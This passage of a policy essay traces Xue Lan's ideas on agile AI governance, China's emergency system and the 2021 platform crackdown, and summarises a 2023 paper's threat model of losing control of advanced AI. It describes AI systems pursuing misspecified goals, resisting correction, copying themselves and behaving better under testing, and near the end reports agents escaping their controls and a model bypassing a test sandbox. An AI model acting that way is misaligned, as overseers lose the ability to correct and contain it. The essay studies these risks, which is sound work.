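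The text changed a good deal in those three months. The April draft required generated content to be true and accurate, which no developer of a language model could guarantee. Under the final measures, providers are to take effective steps to make it more accurate and reliable. The final version dropped the draft's three-month deadline for retraining a model that had produced prohibited content. It also exempted organisations that develop generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China, so that laboratories could experiment. The law firm Slaughter and May saw the revision as a partial rebalancing towards innovation and a more flexible approach, with an explicit commitment to give development and security equal importance.

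This is quick rule-making, and the word "interim" in the title prepares companies for more changes. It is weaker evidence that regulators revise rules as they learn from using them, because the changes between April and July came from consultation, before the measures took effect. Since then, Chinese officials seem to have adapted mainly by adding rules. China Daily, a state newspaper, describes the labelling regime from the deep synthesis rules as a cornerstone of later policy, and Xue mentions that the Cybersecurity Law was revised to cover AI. Adding a rule for each new kind of system is fast, but requirements can accumulate unless someone also removes old ones.

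In an interview with People's Daily that Pekingnology (2026) translated, Xue seems to take back part of the argument. He says that making a law or a regulatory framework must be "rigorous, cautious, and deliberate", and that governance therefore tends to lag. The two positions are compatible if legislatures write lasting laws slowly while ministries issue provisional measures, as they did in 2023. He also praises China for responding quickly with rules when a problem emerges, but calls advance preparation "essential".

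### Where the idea came from

The phrase "agile governance" was in international use before Xue's committee adopted it. In February 2018 the World Economic Forum (2018), which runs the Davos meetings, called for "a new era of agile governance", meaning policymaking that adapts, puts people first and involves others besides governments. The World Economic Forum's white paper *Agile Governance* (2018) followed in April. Its subtitle refers to policymaking in the "Fourth Industrial Revolution", the Forum's name for the present wave of new technologies. The Chinese principles came 14 months after the white paper. In October 2019 Xue gave a lecture in Shanghai whose title combined the Forum's two phrases, as recorded in Tongji University's *The Fourth Industrial Revolution and Agile Governance* (2021). The wording and the dates make the Forum the most likely source of the term.

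The substance of Xue's agile governance also draws partly on Chinese industrial regulation. In 2019 Xue and Zhao Jing published 走向敏捷治理 ("Towards agile governance"), an article on regulating emerging industries. Chinese officials were then promoting "inclusive and prudent" regulation, under which the state gives new kinds of business time to develop and room for mistakes, and intervenes according to the size of the public risk. The legal scholar Liu Quan (2022) traces this policy through a regulation on the business environment that took effect in January 2020 and the five-year plan of March 2021. In 2024 Xue combined the two sets of terms, calling for governance that was "predictable, inclusive, prudent, and agile".

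Emergency management is harder to find among the origins of Xue's agile governance. In the Sinica interview, he explains agility by saying that governments can learn from other spheres such as industry, and he does not mention SARS or H1N1 in that explanation. A radio interview he gave in March 2017 about China's role in governing global risks might have connected emergency management with technology. The notice from Tsinghua University (2017) introduces him as the chief expert of its emergency management research base but does not mention technology.

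Agile governance still resembles Xue's work on epidemics, because its core is acting early on incomplete knowledge and then revising. Chinese officials acted against H1N1 before they knew how deadly it was, and Xue's studies of H1N1 and COVID-19 both questioned how slowly the measures changed afterwards. Xue may have carried this lesson over to agile governance, but anyone who regulates a fast-moving industry could reach the same conclusion without studying epidemics.

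Others did connect emergencies with agility, though after Xue had taken up the term. The World Economic Forum's *Agile Regulation for the Fourth Industrial Revolution* (2020) argues that COVID-19 reinforced the need for speed, because governments had to rush through rule changes for telemedicine and drone delivery. Xue's institute published *AI in the War against Covid-19 in China* (2021), on how government and companies worked together to use AI against the epidemic. Its subject is AI as a tool in an emergency rather than as a source of risk.

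Research on emergencies and on AI governance also overlaps in classifying risks to choose a response. Xue and Zhong classified emergencies by type, level and stage in 2005. *人工智能敏捷治理实践* (2024), a Chinese paper on agile regulation of AI, similarly proposes to classify AI risks and match each class to a set of policy tools. However, it bases its classes on a comparison of AI industries and on international experience in governing them, not on the emergency system.

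### The automobile and its institutions

Xue's work on technology policy shows most clearly in a July 2026 speech, which he revised in translation. In *Xue Lan on AI Governance*, Xue (2026) argues that technology and society shape each other, an idea he takes from science and technology studies. He rejects the belief that better models alone will transform society. He does not mention epidemics or emergency management in the speech.

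His main example is the automobile. For a decade or two after Karl Benz built his prototype, cars were novelties for the rich, and people still relied on horses. Between about 1910 and 1945, a system grew up around the car. The price of Ford's Model T fell from 850 to 300 dollars, and the United States began building highways in 1916. Petrol stations, loans and insurance followed, as did driving licences, traffic lights and traffic law. After the Second World War, the car changed society, bringing suburbs, shopping malls and global oil politics. Xue compares today's large language models to the engines of early cars. The models still lack much of the equivalent of roads and traffic rules, including audits, certification, settled liability for failures, and regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test products under supervision.

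On this view, rules help people to use a technology. Even when AI reads medical images accurately, hospitals hesitate to rely on it until someone settles who is responsible for a fatal mistake. *Professor Xue Lan Addresses UN Global Dialogue Consultation on AI Governance* (2026) reports that Xue took the same view in a speech to a UN consultation in March 2026, describing risk governance and the promotion of development as parts of "the same agenda". Other obstacles come from conflicting interests, which better rules would not remove. Californian officials told Xue that self-driving lorries were technically ready for motorways, but that they expected adoption to be slow because the drivers' unions opposed it.

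By Xue's dates, the institutions around the car took some 35 years to form. He told People's Daily that societies once had decades or even a century to absorb a new technology, and that one can now arrive "like a tsunami". The car is therefore a useful guide to the kinds of institution AI needs, but it offers little help with building them in time.

### Fast rules and the crackdown of 2021

Rules that change quickly make it harder for companies to plan. Liu Quan, who favours inclusive and prudent regulation, warns that its flexibility easily produces uncertainty. He proposes legal remedies, including open decision-making procedures, trials before general adoption, protection for companies and officials who make honest mistakes, and stronger supervision of the regulators.

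China's campaign against its internet companies is the obvious test of agile governance. In late 2020 regulators halted the share offering of Ant Group, a financial technology company, soon after its founder Jack Ma publicly criticised financial regulation. In 2021 they imposed a wave of new restrictions on large online platforms. In *Chinese innovation, regulation and AI*, an interview in The Strategist, the law professor Angela Huyue Zhang finds few if any benefits from the campaign. The interviewer estimates that the companies lost more than a trillion dollars in market value, and Zhang adds that the campaign entrenched the dominant firms and badly damaged investors' confidence.

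Zhang's explanation for the sudden change, as summarised in the HKU Bulletin (2022), is that China's top leaders are generalists who depend on specialised regulators, and those regulators fear making a misstep. They are slow to act and to pass bad news upwards, so problems grow. Once the leadership intervenes, the same agencies compete to look active. Zhang told The Wire China that they then tend to do too much, since few checks restrain them and companies rarely resist. She sees the same pattern in Wuhan, where local officials ignored doctors' warnings and the central government then responded with great force. Xue and his co-authors had also blamed slow local action at the start of epidemics on power being too concentrated at higher levels. If both explanations are right, the same weakness in the hierarchy delays epidemic warnings and technology rules.

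Not everyone accepts that the campaign was a crackdown on technology. According to a DigiChina essay, robotics, semiconductors and biotechnology were almost untouched, and venture capital investment in Chinese technology reached a record in 2021. By contrast, the government forced private tutoring companies to become non-profit. Huang, in a ChinaFile discussion, denies that the campaign was a whim and connects it with the merger of three agencies into a stronger market regulator in 2018. The record investment in 2021 suggests that the damage was at first concentrated in the sectors the government had singled out. It does not refute Zhang's judgement that the campaign damaged investors' confidence, since the effect on investment could have come later.

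The campaign hardly fits Xue's definition of agile governance. Regulators moved fast, but only after years of leniency, and they treated companies as opponents and used heavy-handed tools. But if every failure is dismissed as not really agile, no failure can count as evidence against the idea. Xue conceded part of the objection in 2024, without mentioning the crackdown, when he named worries about unstable capital-market policy as one cause of short-sighted investment in Chinese AI. He responded by putting "predictable" first in his list of what governance should be. Regulators could be both predictable and agile by keeping the procedure stable while the content of the rules changes, for instance by publishing drafts, fixing review dates and giving companies time to adjust.

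With AI, Zhang worries more that regulators will again do too little at first. Zhang (2024) argues that China's lenient treatment of its AI companies could create a regulatory lag that ends in accidents "and even disasters". A hurried correction afterwards would help little if the harm were irreversible.

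## Extreme AI risks and preparation for AI emergencies, 2023 to 2026

Xue and 24 other scholars signed *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton et al., 2023), a short paper mainly about irreversible harm. They warn that people could permanently lose control of advanced AI, and set out what governments and companies should do about it. *Science* published the final version in May 2024. Xue's co-authors include the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and three winners of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing: Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao. Xue is listed ninth. The paper does not show who wrote which part, so it is evidence that Xue endorsed these ideas, but not that they began with him.

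### From growing capability to loss of control

The argument starts with the speed of AI progress. In 2023, spending on training the most advanced models was tripling each year, while chips were becoming 1.4 times more cost-effective and training algorithms 2.5 times more efficient. If these gains multiply, the effective computing power behind a leading model grows about tenfold a year (3 × 1.4 × 2.5 = 10.5). Bengio and colleagues see no fundamental reason for progress to stop at human ability, and they think companies might build systems that outperform people in many critical fields within this decade or the next.

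The danger grows when such systems can act on their own and pursue goals, because the goals may be wrong. A criminal can give a system a harmful goal on purpose, but a well-meaning developer can also do it by accident, since the reward used in training usually fails to capture everything the developer wants. A system rewarded for reducing complaints, for example, might learn to make complaining difficult. Training also never covers every situation, so a system that behaved well in tests may behave badly in a new setting.

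A system with harmful goals and enough skill at hacking, persuasion and planning could then resist correction. It might win people's trust, acquire money, copy itself to servers around the world or plant flaws in the software that banks and governments use. Companies, armies and governments might also hand over control themselves, because those that check every decision their AI makes are slower and spend more than rivals that don't. At some point people may no longer be able to intervene, and the authors name human extinction as a possible outcome.

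Every step in this argument is a possibility rather than a forecast. The authors think preparation is justified anyway, because "the costs of being unprepared far outweigh those of premature preparation". This is the usual reasoning about low-probability, high-impact risks, and its strength depends on how much people would have to spend or give up to prepare. It easily justifies requiring incident reports, but banning a useful technology would require a better estimate of the danger.

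### Safety spending, safety cases and automatic triggers

Bengio and colleagues cite an estimate that only 1 to 3 per cent of publications on AI concern safety. They want large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. The money would go to problems that bigger models do not solve by themselves, such as understanding how a model reaches its decisions. They give no calculation for the one-third figure, saying only that it should be comparable to spending on capabilities.

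Their second proposal concerns risk assessment. Tests can show that a model has a dangerous capability, but they cannot reliably show that it lacks one. A model that fails at hacking in one test may succeed in a slightly different setting or after further training, and an advanced model may behave better because it is being tested. The proposal therefore puts the burden of proof on the developer, who would have to present a safety case, which is a structured argument whose claims others can disprove. The safety case would identify the hazards, describe the precautions and show that the system will not cross agreed red lines. Makers of aircraft and medical devices already work this way. Outside auditors would have access from the start of development, and developers would be liable if their claims proved false.

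The third proposal is for rules that take effect automatically when AI reaches specified capabilities, and relax if progress slows. Politicians who disagree about how fast AI will advance can still agree on such rules, because sceptics expect them to impose little burden. For the most capable systems, governments should be ready to license development, halt it, and require security that can withstand state hackers. Until such laws exist, companies should publish "if-then" commitments, specifying the precautions they will take if they find a given capability.

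The triggers need a wide margin because tests are unreliable. Suppose, with invented figures, that a capability becomes unacceptable at 100 points. Suppose also that tests can understate a model's true score by 30 per cent, and that each new model can be twice as capable as the last. A model that scores 35 may really be at 50, and its successor may be at 100. The strict rules have to begin at a measured 35, when the model still looks harmless.

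Xue's institute supplied a Chinese translation, *人工智能飞速进步背景下的极端风险管理* (2024), to Tsinghua's School of Public Policy and Management. The translation omits the English text's recommendations that regulators require incident reporting and whistleblower protection. It also has governments "managing" development instead of licensing the most capable systems. The translators shortened other passages too, so the omissions may mean little, but they are striking in a country where doctors' warnings failed to reach the public or the leadership in time during two epidemics.

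### Xue's own statements in 2026

Xue described the risks of AI differently in January and July 2026. *Experts call for better governance to deal with AI risks* (Zhou, 2026) reports that in January he told a forum in Shenzhen that people could misuse AI for illegal purposes, that technical flaws such as hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) could bias decisions, and that wide adoption could disrupt employment and incomes. In the People's Daily interview published at the end of July and translated by Pekingnology, he again listed misuse and systemic effects on society, but replaced technical flaws with loss of control, which he called "the most concerning one". He thought that misuse and loss of control had begun to emerge and that systemic effects were only starting to appear.

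The change may reflect the audience more than a change of mind, since Xue had signed a warning about loss of control in 2023. The categories probably come from AI safety research. Caixin's *AI风险防范与治理* (2026) notes that the International AI Safety Report of 2026 also puts malicious use first and malfunction second. Malfunction can include both hallucinations and systems that escape their operators' control. Xue's institute knew the report series, which Bengio leads, and its *Stride Toward the Measurable AI Governance* (2025) describes the report as a systematic classification of risks. Xue's 2005 classification of emergencies was meant instead to settle who should take charge.

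On 30 April 2026 Xue spoke at a public meeting on Capitol Hill in Washington about existential risks from AI. Senator Bernie Sanders chaired it, and the other speakers were Max Tegmark, Zeng Yi and David Krueger, who co-wrote the *Science* paper. According to the transcript in the Institute for AI International Governance's *Strengthening AI Governance and International Cooperation to Address Global Challenges* (2026), Xue called international efforts fragmented and less effective than they should be. He blamed uncertainty about the risks, the pacing problem and rivalry between states. He argued that China and the United States could still cooperate on safety, because neither is safe if the other is not. He suggested joint work on safety standards, safety technologies and "protocols for emergencies", but did not say what such protocols would contain.

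In the July interview, Yang Qiaochu of People's Daily asked whether a pause in frontier AI development could work. Xue did not answer directly. He described a fear that AI could begin to improve itself continuously without human engineers, after which nobody could know how capable it might become. He agreed that this was "a stage that must be avoided". He also said that people must keep ultimate control over AI systems and never delegate value judgements to them.

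His view of self-improvement matches the Beijing statement he signed in March 2024 at the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists. According to the IDAIS website, the statement called for a ban on developing systems that can replicate or improve themselves autonomously, seek power or deceive their creators.

### Preparing for an AI emergency

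The next IDAIS meeting, in Venice in September 2024, produced the most detailed plan for AI emergencies that Xue has signed. *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024), an announcement by the research organisation FAR.AI, names Xue among the governance experts who worked with computer scientists on the proposals. It does not identify who suggested the part about emergencies.

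IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) asks states to create authorities that can detect and respond to AI incidents and catastrophic risks. These authorities would agree on a global contingency plan. An international body would make sure every state adopted minimum measures, including tripwires (signs of danger that trigger action) and a register of models. The statement also proposes early-warning thresholds, set at capability levels where a model may be close to a red line. Above a threshold, states could require independent experts to approve a developer's safety case before training continues. After release, automatic checks would shut down a model operating outside the conditions it was designed for.

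Much of this resembles the emergency system China built after SARS, which has standing bodies, written plans, reporting duties and graded warnings. In 2021 Xue and six colleagues recommended that China set clearer standards for warnings and connect them to responses. The resemblance does not show that the idea came from Xue, however, because the Venice statement presents its thresholds as building on AI companies' "responsible scaling policies".

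Xue's part in the later meetings is less clear. He took part in the Shanghai meeting in July 2025, where the statement concerned AI systems that deceive their developers. The website does not mark him as a signatory, but its records may be incomplete, because it does not mark Hinton or Yao either, and it lists both as prominent participants. Tsinghua University names Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin but not Xue in *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026).

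China's national emergency plan of February 2025 only partly covers AI. Its four types of emergency, as printed in Zhengzhou Daily (2025), do not include AI by name, although accidents now include cybersecurity, data security and information security incidents. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) points out that the plan lists "artificial intelligence security" among the hazards for "mass monitoring and prevention", beside earthquakes, cyberattacks and epidemics. Officials therefore have to watch for AI incidents, but these are not a separate type of emergency and so have no obvious lead ministry. An AI system that attacked a power grid would presumably count as a cybersecurity accident. According to the text from Xinhua, officials should also use "bottom-line" and "extreme-case" thinking, which means preparing for the worst.

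Emergency language has since become common in Chinese AI policy. At a Politburo study session in April 2025, Xi Jinping called for systems of technology monitoring, early risk warning and emergency response, and the five-year plan that followed used very similar language, according to *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan*. Zheng Nanning, an expert in computer vision, gave the lecture at the April session, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China. Xue had lectured the Politburo on emergency management in 2019, but there is no evidence that he had any part in the wording of Xi's remarks or the plan.

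More practical measures followed in September 2025, when a national standards committee issued a guide to emergency response for generative AI services. Guidelines of May 2026 require developers of AI agents to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic Risk* finds that prevention and warning were slower to develop, with concrete mechanisms still in preparation. It suggests borrowing from foreign companies that test models for dangerous capabilities before release and decide in advance what to do at each level of capability.

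Xue comes closest to joining the two fields in an article of October 2026, *人工智能全球治理的现状与机遇* ("The state of global AI governance and its opportunities"). He writes that China advocates a system of law, technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response to keep AI under human control. This nearly repeats the Politburo's formula, so it is little evidence of where his own ideas came from. He also expects China and the United States to begin their talks with a mechanism for notifying each other of risks from frontier models. He wants countries to recognise each other's safety tests, because separate methods now make it hard to check one country's conclusions about a model against another's.

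A notification mechanism would depend, as the reporting of outbreaks does, on making a late report cost more than an honest false alarm.

### Past experience and new problems

Xue does not compare AI with SARS, COVID-19 or emergency management in any of these statements, and there seems to be no published passage in which he does. He had two obvious opportunities in 2026. In Washington, Sanders mentioned the world's response to pandemics before asking about AI. Xue introduced himself as "a student of S&T [science and technology] policy" and did not take up the comparison. In July, Yang asked what made AI harder to govern than climate change or international public health. Xue replied that AI's development was highly uncertain and extremely fast, and did not discuss any epidemic.

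Earlier in that interview Xue said that "new problems cannot be addressed by relying on past experience". Read literally, this would rule out applying any lesson from SARS to AI, along with much of what Xue himself had said. In the same month he used the history of the automobile to explain which institutions AI needs, and the *Science* paper borrows safety cases from aviation and medicine.

More plausibly, Xue was making a narrower point, that governments must prepare in advance because a technology can now spread before society has had decades to adjust. On this reading, old remedies will not fit new dangers, but governments can still learn from earlier cases how to prepare for something unfamiliar. Xue and Zhong's earlier work on SARS suggested something similar, though Xue does not draw the connection.

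### Errors that nobody can correct

Agile governance means acting early with incomplete rules and revising them later, so it works only if society can survive the mistakes made along the way. Suppose regulators let through one serious error in every hundred model releases. They can repair the damage and improve the rules as long as the errors are reversible. But if each error is irreversible, fifty releases carry about a 40 per cent chance of at least one disaster (1 − 0.99⁵⁰), and revising the rules afterwards would not undo the harm.

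Xue allowed for part of this problem in Washington. He said that agile regulators should avoid heavy punishment where a nudge might work, "except for clear danger to public interests". This exception requires the danger to be clear, but Xue had just named uncertainty as one reason people may not foresee AI risks. If a danger becomes clear only after a system has escaped control, the exception applies too late. He also did not say who should decide whether a danger is clear, or on what evidence.

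Thresholds set in advance are one answer. They define clear danger before a company has a valuable model to release and a government has a rival to catch. They also spare regulators the months it would otherwise take to draft a rule. The legal scholar Weng (2025) makes a Chinese case for this approach in *从二阶防控到四阶规避* ("From two-stage control to four-stage avoidance"), using the Chernobyl nuclear accident as a metaphor. Weng wants AI policy to include safety thresholds, worst-case planning and backup systems, and faults existing research for neglecting the future effects of an accident. Thresholds can also specify when to relax the rules, which officials were slow to do with containment during H1N1.

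Still, a threshold works only for a capability that someone has anticipated and can measure. Lu and Xue found in 2016 that emergency plans often failed to match events, and a list of dangerous capabilities could have the same problem.

A more basic objection is that such risks are too speculative to regulate. Su and Jia (2025), in *跨越核技术类比陷阱* ("Beyond the trap of the nuclear analogy"), make many of the arguments that support this objection, although they do not oppose regulation. They describe AI risk as "shared ignorance" because neither regulators nor anyone else can predict what the risks are or where they will occur. Regulators of nuclear technology, by contrast, know what the danger is but may not know where it lies. Su and Jia argue that uncertainty about AI does not mean it will damage international security, and that society has to learn to live with that uncertainty. They warn against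 policy driven by fear and against talk of superintelligence and doomsday that draws attention away from present problems.

Su and Jia mainly criticize the comparison of AI to nuclear weapons. A bomb needs scarce uranium or plutonium and large facilities that inspectors can watch, whereas AI depends on algorithms, data and computing power, and spreads through open-source software into every part of the economy. Controls modelled on nuclear non-proliferation could therefore restrict useful applications and still fail to contain the dangerous ones. The comparison also casts China and the United States as Cold War enemies, which makes cooperation harder. Su and Jia recommend using several comparisons, including electricity, biotechnology and food safety, because no single technology resembles AI closely enough.

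The warning applies to some of what Xue has endorsed. The 2024 Beijing statement, for example, presented the scientific cooperation that helped prevent nuclear war as a model for AI. The warning would apply equally to arguments about AI based on epidemics alone, because viruses do not plan and companies do not compete to make them more capable. It is a much weaker objection to capability thresholds and safety cases, which do not depend on controlling a scarce material.

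If nobody can say which AI system will be dangerous, regulators have reason to be patient and learn by trial and error where mistakes can be repaired, but also to be cautious and demand evidence beforehand where mistakes may be permanent.

In 2025, Su and Jia wrote that AI had not yet had a major crisis comparable to the Cuban missile crisis, which had helped to bring about nuclear controls. Events since then have weakened the charge of speculation. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped their controls and broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. By October, Xue was citing the ability of Anthropic's Mythos model to find security flaws on a large scale, and he called the shortage of shared safety tests a matter of survival. Both cases involved capabilities that the *Science* paper had warned about, though neither was an irreversible loss of control.

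Testing such systems in isolation is a way to learn from them without risking a disaster, but it works only if they stay isolated. In August 2026, Kimi K3, a Chinese model, bypassed the closed environment in which the British AI Security Institute was testing it.
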